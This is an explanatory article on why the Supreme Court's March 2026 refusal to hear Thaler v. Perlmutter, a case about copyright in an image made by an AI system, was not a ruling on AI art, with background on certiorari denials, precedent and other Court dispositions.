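# How the Supreme Court's March 2026 refusal to hear Thaler v. Perlmutter was reported as a ruling on AI art

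## The case and the order of March 2, 2026

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is an American lawsuit over copyright in a picture that Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri, said a machine had made alone. The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and Thaler then lost in two federal courts. In October 2025 he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and on March 2, 2026, the Court declined without giving reasons. The refusal was one line in an order list, a document in which the justices dispose of dozens of requests at a time.

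The Supreme Court declined to hear the case and did not decide whether AI art can have copyright, but many headlines and posts reported that it had "ruled" or "affirmed" that AI art cannot. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, correctly wrote for the National Constitution Center that the Court had denied the appeal "without comment". But in his last paragraph he described the Court as agreeing with the government and the lower court, which nothing in the order supports.

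### From the application to the appeal

Thaler built an AI system called the Creativity Machine. On November 3, 2018, he applied to register the copyright in an image titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". The owner of an American work generally cannot sue an infringer until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to, although copyright itself does not depend on registration. On the form, Thaler named the Creativity Machine as the author, described the image as "created autonomously by machine", and claimed the copyright for himself because he owned the machine.

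The Copyright Office refused Thaler three times, according to the government's Supreme Court filing, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026). It first refused on August 12, 2019, because the work had no human creator. In asking the Office to reconsider, Thaler did not dispute that the machine had worked alone. He argued that requiring a human author for US copyright was unconstitutional and had no support in statute or case law. Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court declines review of AI-generated work copyright case* dates the second refusal to March 30, 2020. The Review Board, the last stage inside the agency, then accepted Thaler's statement that no human had contributed anything creative, and upheld the refusal. It also rejected his fallback argument that the picture was a "work made for hire", whose copyright belongs from the start to an employer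 or a commissioning party, noting that Thaler and the Creativity Machine had no contract.

Thaler sued the Office and its head, the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that lets people challenge decisions of federal agencies in court. On August 18, 2023, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington gave judgment for the government, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". (Bomboy dates her ruling August 3; the petition that Thaler later filed has the right date.)

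In Howell's court, Thaler suggested that he had played a controlling part in the picture by creating, instructing and operating the machine. Howell did not let him make that claim because it contradicted what he had told the Copyright Office from the outset. The appeal was therefore about a fully AI-generated work, meaning one for which nobody claims any human creative contribution. The courts had no AI-assisted work before them, meaning one in which a person uses the software and claims some creative part in the result. Most of what people call AI art is probably closer to AI-assisted work.

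The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, affirmed on March 18, 2025. Judge Patricia Millett wrote for a three-judge panel that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Thaler separately asked the panel and the full court to rehear the case. The court denied both requests on May 12. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2025) on the request to the full court notes that no member of the court had called for a vote.

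### The courts and their vocabulary

The federal courts have three levels. District courts take evidence, settle the facts and give the first judgment. The loser has a right to appeal to a court of appeals, where a panel of three judges normally reviews the case for legal error. The country has twelve regional circuits, each with its own court of appeals, and the D.C. Circuit covers the capital. A thirteenth court of appeals, the Federal Circuit, hears patent appeals and some other types of cases nationwide. The Supreme Court, which has nine justices, is the highest level.

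A litigant in Thaler's position has no right to a Supreme Court hearing. He can only petition for a writ of certiorari ("cert"), which is the Court's discretionary review of a lower court's decision. At least four justices must vote to grant it. A denial of certiorari is the Court's refusal to review the case.

A court's decision whether to hear a case is separate from its decision on the merits, the legal question in dispute. In Thaler's case, the merits were whether a picture with no human author can be copyrighted. If the justices had granted his petition, they would have considered that question and might have affirmed, which means reviewing the lower court's judgment and upholding it. The D.C. Circuit did this with Judge Howell's judgment. When the Supreme Court denies certiorari, it leaves the lower court's judgment in place without reviewing it.

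A decision's holding is the legal rule that the court had to adopt to decide the case. It is binding precedent for later courts that must follow it, and only persuasive authority for courts that may follow it but need not. A district judge in Washington, D.C., must apply the D.C. Circuit's holding about human authors, but a district judge in California answers to a different court of appeals and may adopt Millett's reasoning or decline to.

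### Looking up the case

Thaler's petition to the Supreme Court has the docket number 25-449. The 25 stands for the term that opened in October 2025, and the 449 is the petition's place in that term's sequence. Searching for the number on the Court's website brings up the docket, a dated log of everything the parties filed and the Court did. SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* page reproduces the log, and its main entries are as follows.

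| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 23, 2025 | The Chief Justice extends Thaler's deadline from August 10 to October 9 |
| October 9, 2025 | Thaler files his petition |
| October 28, 2025 | The government waives its right to respond |
| October 31, 2025 | Law professors file a brief; a letter from Thaler's lawyer arrives |
| November 12, 2025 | Phyllis Schlafly Eagles and others file a brief |
| November 25, 2025 | The papers go to the justices for their conference of December 12 |
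| November 26, 2025 | The Court requests a response from the government |
| December 19, 2025 | The government gets more time, to January 26 |
| January 23, 2026 | The government files its brief in opposition |
| February 9, 2026 | Thaler files his reply |
| February 11, 2026 | The papers go to the justices for their conference of February 27 |
| March 2, 2026 | "Petition DENIED" |
| March 8, 2026 | A law professor submits a late brief |

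The conference is the private meeting at which the justices vote on petitions. When the Court decides a case on the merits after full review, the docket shows an entry granting the petition, then merits briefs, an oral argument and an opinion. Thaler's docket has none of these before the final disposition. The boxes for argument, opinion, vote and author at the top of the SCOTUSblog page all read "N/A".

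Some of the docket entries are easy to overread. The government waived its right to answer Thaler's petition, as respondents often do when they think a petition is weak. The Court then asked for an answer anyway, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) confirmed in a letter to the clerk. Observers took this as a hopeful sign for Thaler. *U.S. Supreme Court could take up its first AI case* (2026), a February 27 post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, put the chances of a grant at "very high", partly because the Court had made no such request when Thaler brought an earlier petition about AI inventors and patents. The same post conceded that a single justice is enough to prompt a request, so the entry shows only that at least one justice wanted to read the government's side. The Court denied the petition on March 2, three days after the post.

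The letter of October 31, *Request to Hold Petition for Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), has even less to do with art. In it, Thaler's lawyers asked the justices to put his petition aside until they had dealt with *Blanche v. Perlmutter* and *Trump v. Slaughter*, two disputes over the president's power to dismiss officials, one of whom was Perlmutter herself. The docket shows no ruling on the request, and the petition went ahead in the usual way.

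The two outside briefs both asked the Court to take the case but sought opposite results. The professors urged the justices to rule against the D.C. Circuit. Phyllis Schlafly Eagles, a conservative advocacy group, and its co-signatory urged them to confirm that AI-created works are ineligible for copyright. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* reported on the day of the denial that the Court had turned down both invitations. Headlines saying that the justices had declared AI art uncopyrightable on March 2 described something close to the ruling that the Eagles had requested and the Court had declined to make.

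### The question nobody answered

A petition opens with a "question presented", the issue that the petitioner wants the Court to decide. This is the most that the Court could have been expected to settle. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Ryan Abbott asked on Thaler's behalf whether copyright is available for works "outputted by an AI system without a direct, traditional authorial contribution" from a human. Sauer and colleagues, answering for the government, asked more narrowly whether the court of appeals had correctly upheld the refusal to register an image "for which no human author had been identified".

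Abbott's wording of the question covers a whole class of works, and its scope depends on what "direct" and "traditional" mean. A work made by typing a long series of prompts might or might not be included. The government's wording covers one application and what the applicant had put on the form. If the Court had granted the petition, the choice between the two wordings could have mattered a great deal to artists who use AI. Because the Court denied it, neither question was answered, and a report that presents either one as settled by the Supreme Court is wrong.

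### The order list and the Journal

The docket entry is a clerk's summary of the order, which itself appears in an order list. The Court posts these lists on its website by date, usually on a Monday morning. In the list issued on February 23, a week before the one that included Thaler, each case under the heading "CERTIORARI DENIED" is identified only by its docket number and the names of the parties (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). Within a few months, the Court replaces each list with a paginated version, which controls if the two differ, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's orders page.

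The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) also writes out the same orders as sentences in the Journal, its official minutes for each term. Thaler's entry for March 2 is on pages 402–403. It contains the docket number, the parties, the court below and one sentence denying the petition. The entry has no explanation or named author, and no justice noted a dissent.

The Court denied 62 petitions that day, and 60 of the entries, including Thaler's, have no notes about individual justices. The two exceptions are on page 407. In *Johnson v. High Desert State Prison*, Justice Kagan noted that she would have granted the petition, and Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, dissented from the denial. In *Maryland v. 3M*, Justice Alito took no part. The Journal includes such notes when justices choose to make them, so Thaler's entry shows that no justice noted a dissent. *Supreme Court Declines Case About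 Copyrights for Material Created by AI* (Vadum, 2026) goes slightly further than the Journal supports when it states that "no justices dissented", because a justice can vote to hear a case and keep the vote private.

An actual affirmance appears three pages earlier, in the entry for *Villarreal v. Texas*, which the Court decided on February 25. The entry reads "Judgment affirmed", followed by the names of the justice who wrote the opinion and those who wrote separately. A reporter can check for that phrase in under a minute before writing that the Supreme Court "affirmed" a ruling.

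### Whether Thaler asked again

The Court's rules give a petitioner 25 days after a denial to ask for rehearing, which gave Thaler until March 27. Such requests almost never succeed, and he appears not to have made one. SCOTUSblog's docket showed no rehearing petition by April 16, and the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter* page, which follows the case past the denial, mentions none. The Journal's April 6 list of refused rehearings includes May Chen, whose petition the Court denied on the same day as Thaler's, but not Thaler.

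The one later docket entry, dated March 8, is *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Professor Lea Bishop* (2026), in which Bishop, a law professor, asked permission to file a brief after the deadline and in support of neither side. At a glance, it could be mistaken for a rehearing request. The clerk's office had declined an earlier version in January, and the new one reached the docket six days after the Court had finished with the case.

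## Which Supreme Court actions set precedent

A denial of certiorari sets no precedent because it contains no holding. The Supreme Court's March 2 order therefore gives judges no rule to apply in later disputes over AI art, though they can look for guidance in the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Thaler*.

### Where the rule about denials comes from

The Court has been telling lawyers this for more than a century. Lawyers usually cite *United States v. Carver* (1923), a case about unpaid bills for supplies to two steamships. The US government owned the ships and had chartered them to a company that went bankrupt, and the suppliers tried to collect from the government. Their claim depended on whether they would have had a lien on the ships, meaning a right to payment out of the vessel itself, if the ships had been privately owned. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that they would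 not, because the company had promised in the charter not to let any lien arise, and the suppliers could have learned this by making reasonable inquiries.

The suppliers had pointed to two lower-court decisions about other ships, *The Yankee* and *The Oceana*, in which the Supreme Court had denied certiorari. Holmes wrote that a denial "imports no expression of opinion upon the merits of the case", and remarked that the bar had been told this many times. He therefore thought it unnecessary to decide whether the two decisions supported the suppliers. The Court gave its earlier denials no weight when it took up the subject itself, and its denial of Thaler's petition will likewise carry no weight if the Court later hears a case about AI-generated works.

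Holmes stated the rule without defending it. Justice Felix Frankfurter gave reasons for it on January 9, 1950, in an opinion attached to the denial of certiorari in *Maryland v. Baltimore Radio Show*. A Baltimore court had imposed contempt fines over local radio broadcasts about a man in custody on a murder charge. Maryland's highest court threw out the convictions on free-speech grounds, over a dissent. The state asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that the Maryland judges had misread three Supreme Court precedents and that no other court could correct them. The justices declined. Frankfurter thought the public was especially likely to misunderstand this denial because the case concerned the freedom of the press to report on crime.

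A denial of certiorari shows only that fewer than four justices wanted to review the decision below. The justices who vote against review may have different reasons. The petition may have come too late, or the judgment may not be final. If the case comes from a state court, state law alone may support the result, in which case the Supreme Court has no power to review it. A petition without these defects can still fail because the record is unclear or because some justices want more lower courts to consider the issue first. The denial alone does not show each justice's reasons.

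Frankfurter considered the suggestion that the Court avoid the confusion by giving its reasons, but he thought it impractical. In the previous three terms, the Court had decided 260, 217 and 224 cases on the merits and denied 1,260, 1,105 and 1,189 petitions, or about five denials for every decision. The justices did not have time to explain every denial, even briefly, and often they had not agreed on a single reason.

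Frankfurter also warned against counting recorded dissents from a denial, because other justices may have voted the same way without noting it. He concluded that the order did not "remotely imply approval or disapproval" of what the Maryland court had said, so the denial supported neither the Maryland majority nor the dissent. Time magazine described the denial accurately the following week, reporting that the Court had "refused to review the case" and, as usual, had given no reason.

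An opinion attached to a denial represents the views of only the justices who sign it. The Court posts these opinions on a separate web page, *Opinions Relating to Orders*, and a reporter who quotes one should attribute the words to the justice, not the Court. Frankfurter's reasoning in the radio case was therefore not binding when he wrote it. He repeated it in *Agoston v. Pennsylvania* in October 1950, this time citing two decisions in which the full Court had already followed Holmes, *House v. Mayo* (1945) and *Sunal v. Large* (1947).

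The Court later adopted Frankfurter's explanation as well. In *Teague v. Lane* (1989), a prisoner argued that several justices had undermined an older precedent on jury selection in opinions they wrote when the Court denied certiorari in someone else's case. The Court rejected the argument, quoting Holmes's sentence and citing Frankfurter on the variety of considerations behind a denial. It concluded that denials should have no precedential value, and added that opinions accompanying a denial cannot have the effect of a decision on the merits. *Teague* is probably the most useful of these cases for anyone correcting a headline, because the Court addressed precedent explicitly.

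Justice Robert Jackson had objected to part of this doctrine in *Brown v. Allen* (1953). He thought it unrealistic to insist that a denial means nothing, since everyone knows that a substantial majority of the justices found some reason to leave the judgment alone. Yet he agreed that a denial creates no precedent and said that it lets the judgment stand, with whatever consequences that has for the parties. In a 1978 tax case, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote separately to discuss what a denial signifies, and a dissenting justice replied in a footnote that Jackson had answered him 25 years earlier. The two sides disagree about how much a denial reveals of the justices' thinking, but neither claims that a denial binds other courts.

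### The rule of four

The threshold that Frankfurter mentioned, known as the rule of four, is a custom of the Court and appears in no statute. Justices described it to Congress in the 1920s, when they were asking for the freedom to choose most of their cases. Four of the nine justices can bring a case before the Court, but reversing a lower court takes five votes when all nine take part.

Even if three justices concluded that the D.C. Circuit was wrong and voted to hear Thaler's case, the docket would read "Petition DENIED", because granting a petition takes four votes. The entry would be the same if two justices, one or none had voted to grant it. Nobody outside the Court can tell which of these happened unless a justice chooses to disclose a vote.

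The six who voted to deny need not agree with the D.C. Circuit either. Some of them might think its decision was wrong but consider Thaler's case a "poor vehicle," meaning that its facts and record make it poorly suited to settling the legal question. If two of the six took that view, they and the other three would form a majority that disagreed with the ruling the Court had just left in place. Nothing suggests that the votes in *Thaler* actually fell this way. But a reporter would need to know that five justices agreed with the D.C. Circuit to say that the Court did, and the order does not identify any who agreed.

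A vote to hear a case is also weak evidence of how a justice would rule. A justice who thinks the lower court was right may still want to hear the case so that the rule applies nationwide. Phyllis Schlafly Eagles asked the Court to take *Thaler* for this reason. Four justices could therefore have voted to grant Thaler's petition, and he could still have lost 9–0.

### Classifying what the Court did

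The U.S. Supreme Court disposes of the vast majority of cases filed with it through unsigned orders, according to its *Orders of the Court* (2026) page. Most of these orders are denials, but some of the others bind lower courts, and a few contain the word "affirmed" without settling any legal question. The table covers the actions a reporter is most likely to encounter. Its third column concerns only the Supreme Court's own action, and a lower court's decision may keep whatever force it already had.

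| What the Court did | Did it decide the merits? | Must other courts follow? | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on the merits | Yes | Yes | "ruled", "held", "affirmed", "reversed" |
| Summary reversal | Yes, without full briefing or argument | Yes | "reversed without hearing argument" |
| Summary affirmance of a mandatory appeal | Yes, usually without giving reasons | Yes, on the precise questions that the Court had to decide | "upheld the judgment without an opinion" |
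| Affirmance by an equally divided Court | No; the justices considered the merits and split evenly | No | "split 4–4, leaving the ruling in place" |
| Lack of a quorum (28 U.S.C. 2109) | No | No | "could not consider the case" |
| Vacating and sending back, without a full opinion | Usually not | No | "threw out the ruling and ordered the lower court to reconsider" |
| Dismissal after granting review | No | No | "dismissed the case without deciding it" |
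| Emergency order | No; it settles what happens while the case continues | Partly, when they face similar requests for temporary relief | "allowed for now", "blocked for now" |
| Denial of certiorari | No | No | "declined to hear", "left the ruling in place" |

When a majority of the Supreme Court joins an opinion on the merits, every federal and state court must follow its holding on federal law, which includes copyright. A headline that says the Court "ruled" leads most readers to assume it issued such an opinion.

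A summary reversal is a decision on the merits, but it is easy to overlook because it arrives in or alongside an order list, often unsigned and without oral argument. In June 2026, the Court reversed a ruling in favor of Pedro Hernandez, who had confessed to a murder and challenged the way the police obtained the confession. The blog *SCOTUS Watch* (2026) relayed a summary by the legal journalist Mark Joseph Stern, who counted the vote as 6–3. In Stern's account, the majority found no violation of "clearly established" rights, the standard that a state prisoner must often meet in federal court. News reports could correctly say that the Court ruled against Hernandez, but not that it approved the police tactics, because a tactic can be unlawful without violating a right that earlier decisions had clearly established.

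Mandatory appeals are rare today. Congress abolished most of them in 1988, and many of those that remain concern electoral districts. The Court has no discretion to turn such an appeal away, so even a one-line disposition generally decides the merits. In one such case, the Court dismissed for lack of a substantial federal question an appeal that challenged California's obscenity law. A federal court in California then declined to treat the one-line dismissal as binding. In *Hicks v. Miranda* (1975), the Supreme Court held that it was binding, because the justices could have refused to decide the merits only if the case had come to them through a petition for certiorari. Summary affirmances are binding too, but in *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977) the Court limited their reach to the precise issues necessarily decided, and said that they do not endorse the lower court's reasoning.

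Thaler's case came by petition, so *Hicks v. Miranda* does not make the March 2 order a ruling. *Hicks* does explain why an order's length is a bad test of whether it sets precedent. A one-line order can look as uninformative as the denial of a petition and still bind every lower court in the country, because the justices were required to decide the case.

When the justices split evenly, usually because one has stepped aside, they affirm the lower court's judgment by default without setting a precedent. In *Costco v. Omega* (2010), a copyright case, they divided 4–4 over whether a retailer could resell Swiss watches obtained through importers without the copyright owner's permission, which left in place a Ninth Circuit decision against the retailer. Less than three years later, in *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), the full Court decided the same underlying question the other way, 6–3,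 without having to overrule *Costco*.

The Court can also grant a petition, erase the lower court's judgment and return the case in a single order, generally so that the lower court can take account of a newer Supreme Court decision. On May 18, 2026, it did this with two cases about whether private parties may sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, telling the lower courts to reconsider in light of *Callais*, a recent decision on the same section. *SCOTUS Watch* (2026) quoted the journalist Chris Geidner, who wrote that the Court "sidesteps ruling" on private enforcement. Justice Jackson dissented because *Callais* had not dealt with that question, and she would have summarily reversed. The majority's order took away the winning parties' judgments without giving the binding answer that a summary reversal would have produced.

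The Court sometimes agrees to hear a case and later dismisses it without deciding it. In June 2025, it dismissed *Laboratory Corporation of America v. Davis*, a dispute about class actions, about five weeks after oral argument. The effect is nearly the same as if the justices had denied the petition at the start, but someone who remembers the argument may easily assume a ruling followed.

Emergency orders are the hardest to classify. They decide what will happen while a lawsuit continues. In *Trump v. Boyle* (July 2025), the Court allowed President Trump to remove three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission while their case went on. The Court wrote in its unsigned order that such interim orders are "not conclusive as to the merits" but should inform how lower courts use their discretion in similar cases. A district judge considering a similar request must therefore take the order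 into account, even though the legal question remains formally open. "Ruled" is too strong for an order like this unless the writer also says that the ruling is temporary.

### Two copyright cases on October 19, 2026

Seven months after *Thaler*, the Court disposed of two other copyright petitions on the same day, each in a different way. Both times, it left the lower court's judgment in place and decided nothing about copyright.

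One was *BMG Rights Management v. Vetter*. American law lets songwriters take back rights they signed away decades earlier, a process called termination. Cyril Vetter, who co-wrote the 1962 song "Double Shot (Of My Baby's Love)", wanted his rights back worldwide, but the music publisher BMG argued that he could recover them only for the United States. In January 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for Vetter. BMG and other publishers petitioned the Supreme Court, and film studios and record companies, which also had a lot at stake, filed briefs.

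The U.S. Supreme Court's *Docket for 25-1391* (2026) records that Justices Sotomayor, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson took no part in the case. That left five justices, one short of the quorum the Court needs to act on a case. Under section 2109 of Title 28 of the US Code, if the remaining justices think that the case cannot be heard in the next term either, the Court must affirm the lower court's judgment "with the same effect as upon affirmance by an equally divided court". The five justices concluded that the case could not be heard then, so the order on the docket reads "the judgment is affirmed".

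The four justices gave no reason for stepping aside. In *Supreme Court Can't Take up Copyright Case*, an article for the nonprofit Free Law Project, Nadia Hicks (2026) notes that all four have book deals with Penguin Random House, which, like BMG, is owned by Bertelsmann. She also points to *Baker v. Coates*, a May 2025 copyright case in which Bertelsmann was a defendant, five justices stepped aside, and the Court again lacked a quorum.

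The other petition came from Frederick Allen, a videographer who had spent years filming the recovery of Blackbeard's flagship, the *Queen Anne's Revenge*, off North Carolina. He sued the state for using his footage without permission. The Supreme Court had already heard his case once, in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), and ruled against him on the merits, holding that Congress had not validly removed the states' immunity from copyright suits. He went back to the district court with a different constitutional theory, and the judge let him pursue it.

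On January 23, 2026, the Fourth Circuit ended that attempt. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Nixes Blackbeard Ship Copyright Suit Revival* (2026), the judges held that Allen should have raised the new theory before the Supreme Court rejected the old one. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *Blackbeard's revenge* adds that the court found that the state's immunity barred the claims. Allen petitioned again, and on October 19 the Court denied certiorari. Law360's *High Court Skips Blackbeard Shipwreck Copyright Clash* correctly reported that the Court had "declined to hear" the case. Weston's (2026) title, *Decade-long copyright battle over Blackbeard's shipwreck ends at nation's highest court*, is also defensible, because "ends" describes what happened to the lawsuit and makes no claim about the law.

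The two outcomes differ in legal form. The Supreme Court entered its own judgment in *Vetter*, affirming the Fifth Circuit, but it entered none in Allen's case, so the Fourth Circuit's decision stands. The orders also allow different inferences about the votes. Fewer than four justices voted to hear Allen. The affirmance in *Vetter* doesn't show whether the five remaining justices agreed with the Fifth Circuit, because the law required them to affirm even if all five thought it was wrong.

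For the parties, the difference hardly matters. Vetter keeps the worldwide rights he won, and Allen's revived claims are over. *Bonus 258*, by the law professor Vladeck (2026), describes the *Vetter* order as an "affirmance without opinion" with the same practical effect as a denial.

Neither order creates a national rule. Congress gave the *Vetter* affirmance only the effect of an even split, in which no view of the law has a majority. In Allen's case, the Court did not rule on the law. Even if it had agreed to hear the case, it might not have resolved the copyright dispute, because Allen's petition (2026) opened with a procedural question about when appeals courts may review issues in an unfinished case. The only nationwide precedent from these two lawsuits is still the 2020 merits decision.

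Music publishers, songwriters and buyers of song catalogs may now face different rules on worldwide termination in different parts of the country, according to Law360's *Copyright Ruling Leaves Worldwide Rights In Legal Limbo*. A Supreme Court ruling would have given them a single nationwide rule.

The *Vetter* order also shows that searching for the word "affirmed" is not a reliable way to check a report. The order contains the word, but a headline saying that the Supreme Court had affirmed songwriters' worldwide rights would still have misled nearly every reader. Birle (2026), in *Supreme Court unable to consider copyright case after four justices recuse*, avoided the problem by putting the reason for the outcome in the headline. Law360's *4 Justices Sit Out Appeal, Leaving Copyright Ruling Intact* did the same, and its summary stated that the Court had not denied the appeal. A reporter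 who finds "affirmed" in an order still needs to check whether the justices reached the merits. That check is unnecessary for *Thaler*, because the March 2 order does not contain the word.

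## What a silent denial says about the justices' views

A denial of certiorari sets no precedent, but it could still be evidence of what the justices think, since they had the arguments against the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Thaler* before them and let the decision stand. Inferring that they probably agree with it is different from claiming that the Court ruled. But on realistic assumptions, this denial should raise anyone's estimate of the probability that the Court agrees by only a percentage point or two.

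### The criteria for review

The Court sets out its criteria in Rule 10 of its rules. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Considerations Governing Review on Certiorari* (2002), as the rule is titled, the Court grants a petition "only for compelling reasons". Cordray and Cordray, in *Strategy in Supreme Court Case Selection*, reprint the full list. For a case from a federal court of appeals, the reasons are that the court:

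- disagreed with another court of appeals on the same important matter, or with a state's highest court on an important federal question;
- departed so far from normal judicial procedure that the Supreme Court needs to step in;
- decided an important question of federal law that the Supreme Court has not settled but should;
- decided an important federal question in a way that conflicts with the Supreme Court's own decisions.

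The justices do not have to follow the list, but it does not include ordinary mistakes by a lower court. The rule also states that the Court rarely takes a case just because a lower court got the facts wrong or misapplied a correctly stated rule of law. A justice can therefore think a decision is wrong and still see no reason to review it.

Cordray and Cordray report that the Court is much more likely to hear a case when there is a genuine conflict among lower courts. In the 1978 tax case in which he discussed the meaning of denials, Stevens wrote that the absence of a conflict was "plainly a sufficient reason" to deny the petition. Justice Harry Blackmun, who wanted to hear the case, wrote that he hoped his colleagues were not simply avoiding a complicated and unglamorous subject. Even two justices on the same Court gave different accounts of why it might have turned the case down, and an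 outsider reading a one-line order has much less information than they did.

### The arguments over whether to hear Thaler

Sauer and colleagues, writing for the government, urged the justices to deny the petition, arguing in part that the D.C. Circuit was right and that no other court of appeals disagreed with it. They pointed to the Seventh Circuit, which had written in *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011) that copyrightable works must have human authors. The Ninth Circuit had required "some element of human creativity" in *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), a dispute over a book whose contents both sides attributed to celestial beings.

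Their third reason was that Thaler's own statements had made the case too narrow. He had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked alone, so the justices could decide only whether a machine can be an author, not how much a person must contribute to an AI-assisted work. Meanwhile, the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material between March 2023 and January 2025. Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, called this framing strategic because it tied the case to its unusual facts and left open the harder questions about collaboration between people and AI.

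Abbott answered in *Reply Brief in Support of Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the case was "an ideal vehicle" because the record was simple, nobody disputed the facts, and there were no procedural obstacles. He explained the lack of conflict among courts by saying that Thaler's was the first published refusal to register a work because of AI, and the first court challenge to such a refusal. He argued that waiting years for courts to disagree would put Americans at a disadvantage because Britain and China already protected some AI-generated works.

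Abbott also disputed the claim that the case was narrow. The Office makes applicants disclaim any AI-generated part of a work, he wrote, even when a person has guided the software at length. It had refused to protect the images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose author had written hundreds or thousands of prompts, and to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a prize-winning picture that took at least 624 prompts. Abbott wrote that Thaler had disclaimed only "traditional human authorship" and had contributed by building and using the machine.

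This last point undercuts the claim that the record was simple. Before crediting Thaler with a creative contribution, the justices would have had to decide what he had told the Office and whether he could still change his account. The district court had held that he could not, and the D.C. Circuit declined to revisit that holding because his opening brief had not challenged it. A justice who wanted to settle the law on AI-assisted works had good reason to wait for someone who had claimed a contribution from the start. Jason Allen, who made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, had already sued the Office in Colorado in September 2024.

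In February, Abbott told the justices that the question needed an answer now, even though he had asked them to wait little more than three months earlier. In the *Request to Hold Petition for Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*, he described the field as one of "rapidly evolving law and policy" and warned that going ahead could entrench rules that would soon be out of date.

### The friend-of-the-court briefs

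People outside a lawsuit can file friend-of-the-court briefs to tell the justices why it matters to others. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Prof. Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid*, a group of 14 professors, researchers and lawyers, including Yanisky-Ravid and Lessig, argued that the question was important enough to satisfy Rule 10. They wrote that the core copyright industries contributed about $3.37 trillion to the American economy in 2023, or 12.31% of GDP. They also argued that the Copyright Office's guidance was too vague for applicants to follow, and that the resulting uncertainty discouraged investment and hurt small businesses and individual creators most. A justice could accept all of this and still prefer to take up the question in a later case.

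In *Brief of Amici Curiae Phyllis Schlafly Eagles*, Schlafly instead complained that the D.C. Circuit had relied on the Copyright Act without deciding whether the Constitution also requires a human author. If it does, Congress could not give copyright to a machine's work by amending the Act. He wanted the justices to resolve this question even if the D.C. Circuit had reached the correct result, and he compared the case to *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), in which the Court held that the Constitution requires originality for copyright.

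He also suggested that the justices could send the constitutional question back for the lower court to consider first. The D.C. Circuit had not decided that question, which is a possible reason for denying the petition, since the Supreme Court generally prefers to review issues that a lower court has already decided.

### Why the order fits several explanations

Some justices vote against hearing a case because they dislike the lower court's ruling and expect the Supreme Court to uphold it. They may choose to leave a bad decision in place in one part of the country rather than see the Court adopt it for everyone. Perry calls these votes "defensive denials" in *Deciding to Decide*, a study based on interviews with Supreme Court insiders, and FindLaw describes the practice as having a long history. A justice who sympathized with Thaler but expected the D.C. Circuit's view to prevail could have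 voted to deny his petition for this reason. Nothing suggests that any justice did so, but the order would look the same if one had.

| Possible reason for voting to deny | What it implies about the justice's view of the D.C. Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|
| The ruling was correct | Agreement |
| No other court of appeals disagreed | Nothing |
| Thaler's disclaimers made the case a poor vehicle | Nothing |
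| Lower courts should consider the constitutional question first | Nothing |
| The Court would probably affirm, and the justice did not want that | Disagreement |

The government's brief alone offered enough material for six or more votes to deny without any agreement about authorship.

### Denials that did carry information

Some scholars think the official doctrine goes too far in treating denials as meaningless. The law professor Peter Linzer made the best-known case for this view in *The Meaning of Certiorari Denials* (1979), arguing that a denial is sometimes an imperfect sign of the justices' preliminary attitudes.

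Cordray and Cordray later used the private papers of Justices Blackmun, Brennan and Marshall to compare votes on whether to hear a case with votes on the merits. Justices who tended to agree on the merits also tended to agree on which cases to hear, which suggests that their views of the merits influenced both votes. But the link was loose. More than a quarter of the cases that the justices had unanimously agreed to hear ended in a 5–4 decision, and more than a third of those granted with the minimum four votes ended in a unanimous one. The comparison also covers only cases that the Court agreed to hear, so it is indirect evidence about denials.

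The strongest modern example is from October 6, 2014, when the Court denied seven petitions from states defending their bans on same-sex marriage. Three courts of appeals had struck the bans down, and the justices had put those rulings on hold. The denials let the rulings take effect, and couples in several states could marry. Arizona's attorney general decided that another appeal would be so hopeless that it would break the federal rule against frivolous filings.

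Judges disagreed about what the Supreme Court's denials in the same-sex marriage cases meant. *Sutton on Denial of Certiorari in the SSM Appeals* (Blackman, 2014) recounts that Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit asked whether they showed that a constitutional right to same-sex marriage was inevitable, and answered "Maybe; maybe not." His court upheld the marriage bans before it. Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey dissented, and counted the denials among the developments that freed lower courts from an old Supreme Court order against such a right. Blackman thought Sutton had stated the rule on precedent correctly but had underplayed the Supreme Court's decision to let the marriages begin. On WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, the *New York Times* reporter Adam Liptak later cited the denials as an example of when letting a decision stand was "very meaningful".

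Those who saw a signal in the October 2014 denials turned out to be right when the Court reversed the Sixth Circuit by 5–4 in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in June 2015. The same nine justices had been on the Court in October, and the four who dissented in *Obergefell* could have granted the earlier petitions by themselves. At least one of them must have voted not to hear the cases, presumably while rejecting the rulings that the denials left in place. The denials were a sign of how the Court as a whole would probably rule, but anyone who took them to mean that every justice agreed with those rulings would have been misled.

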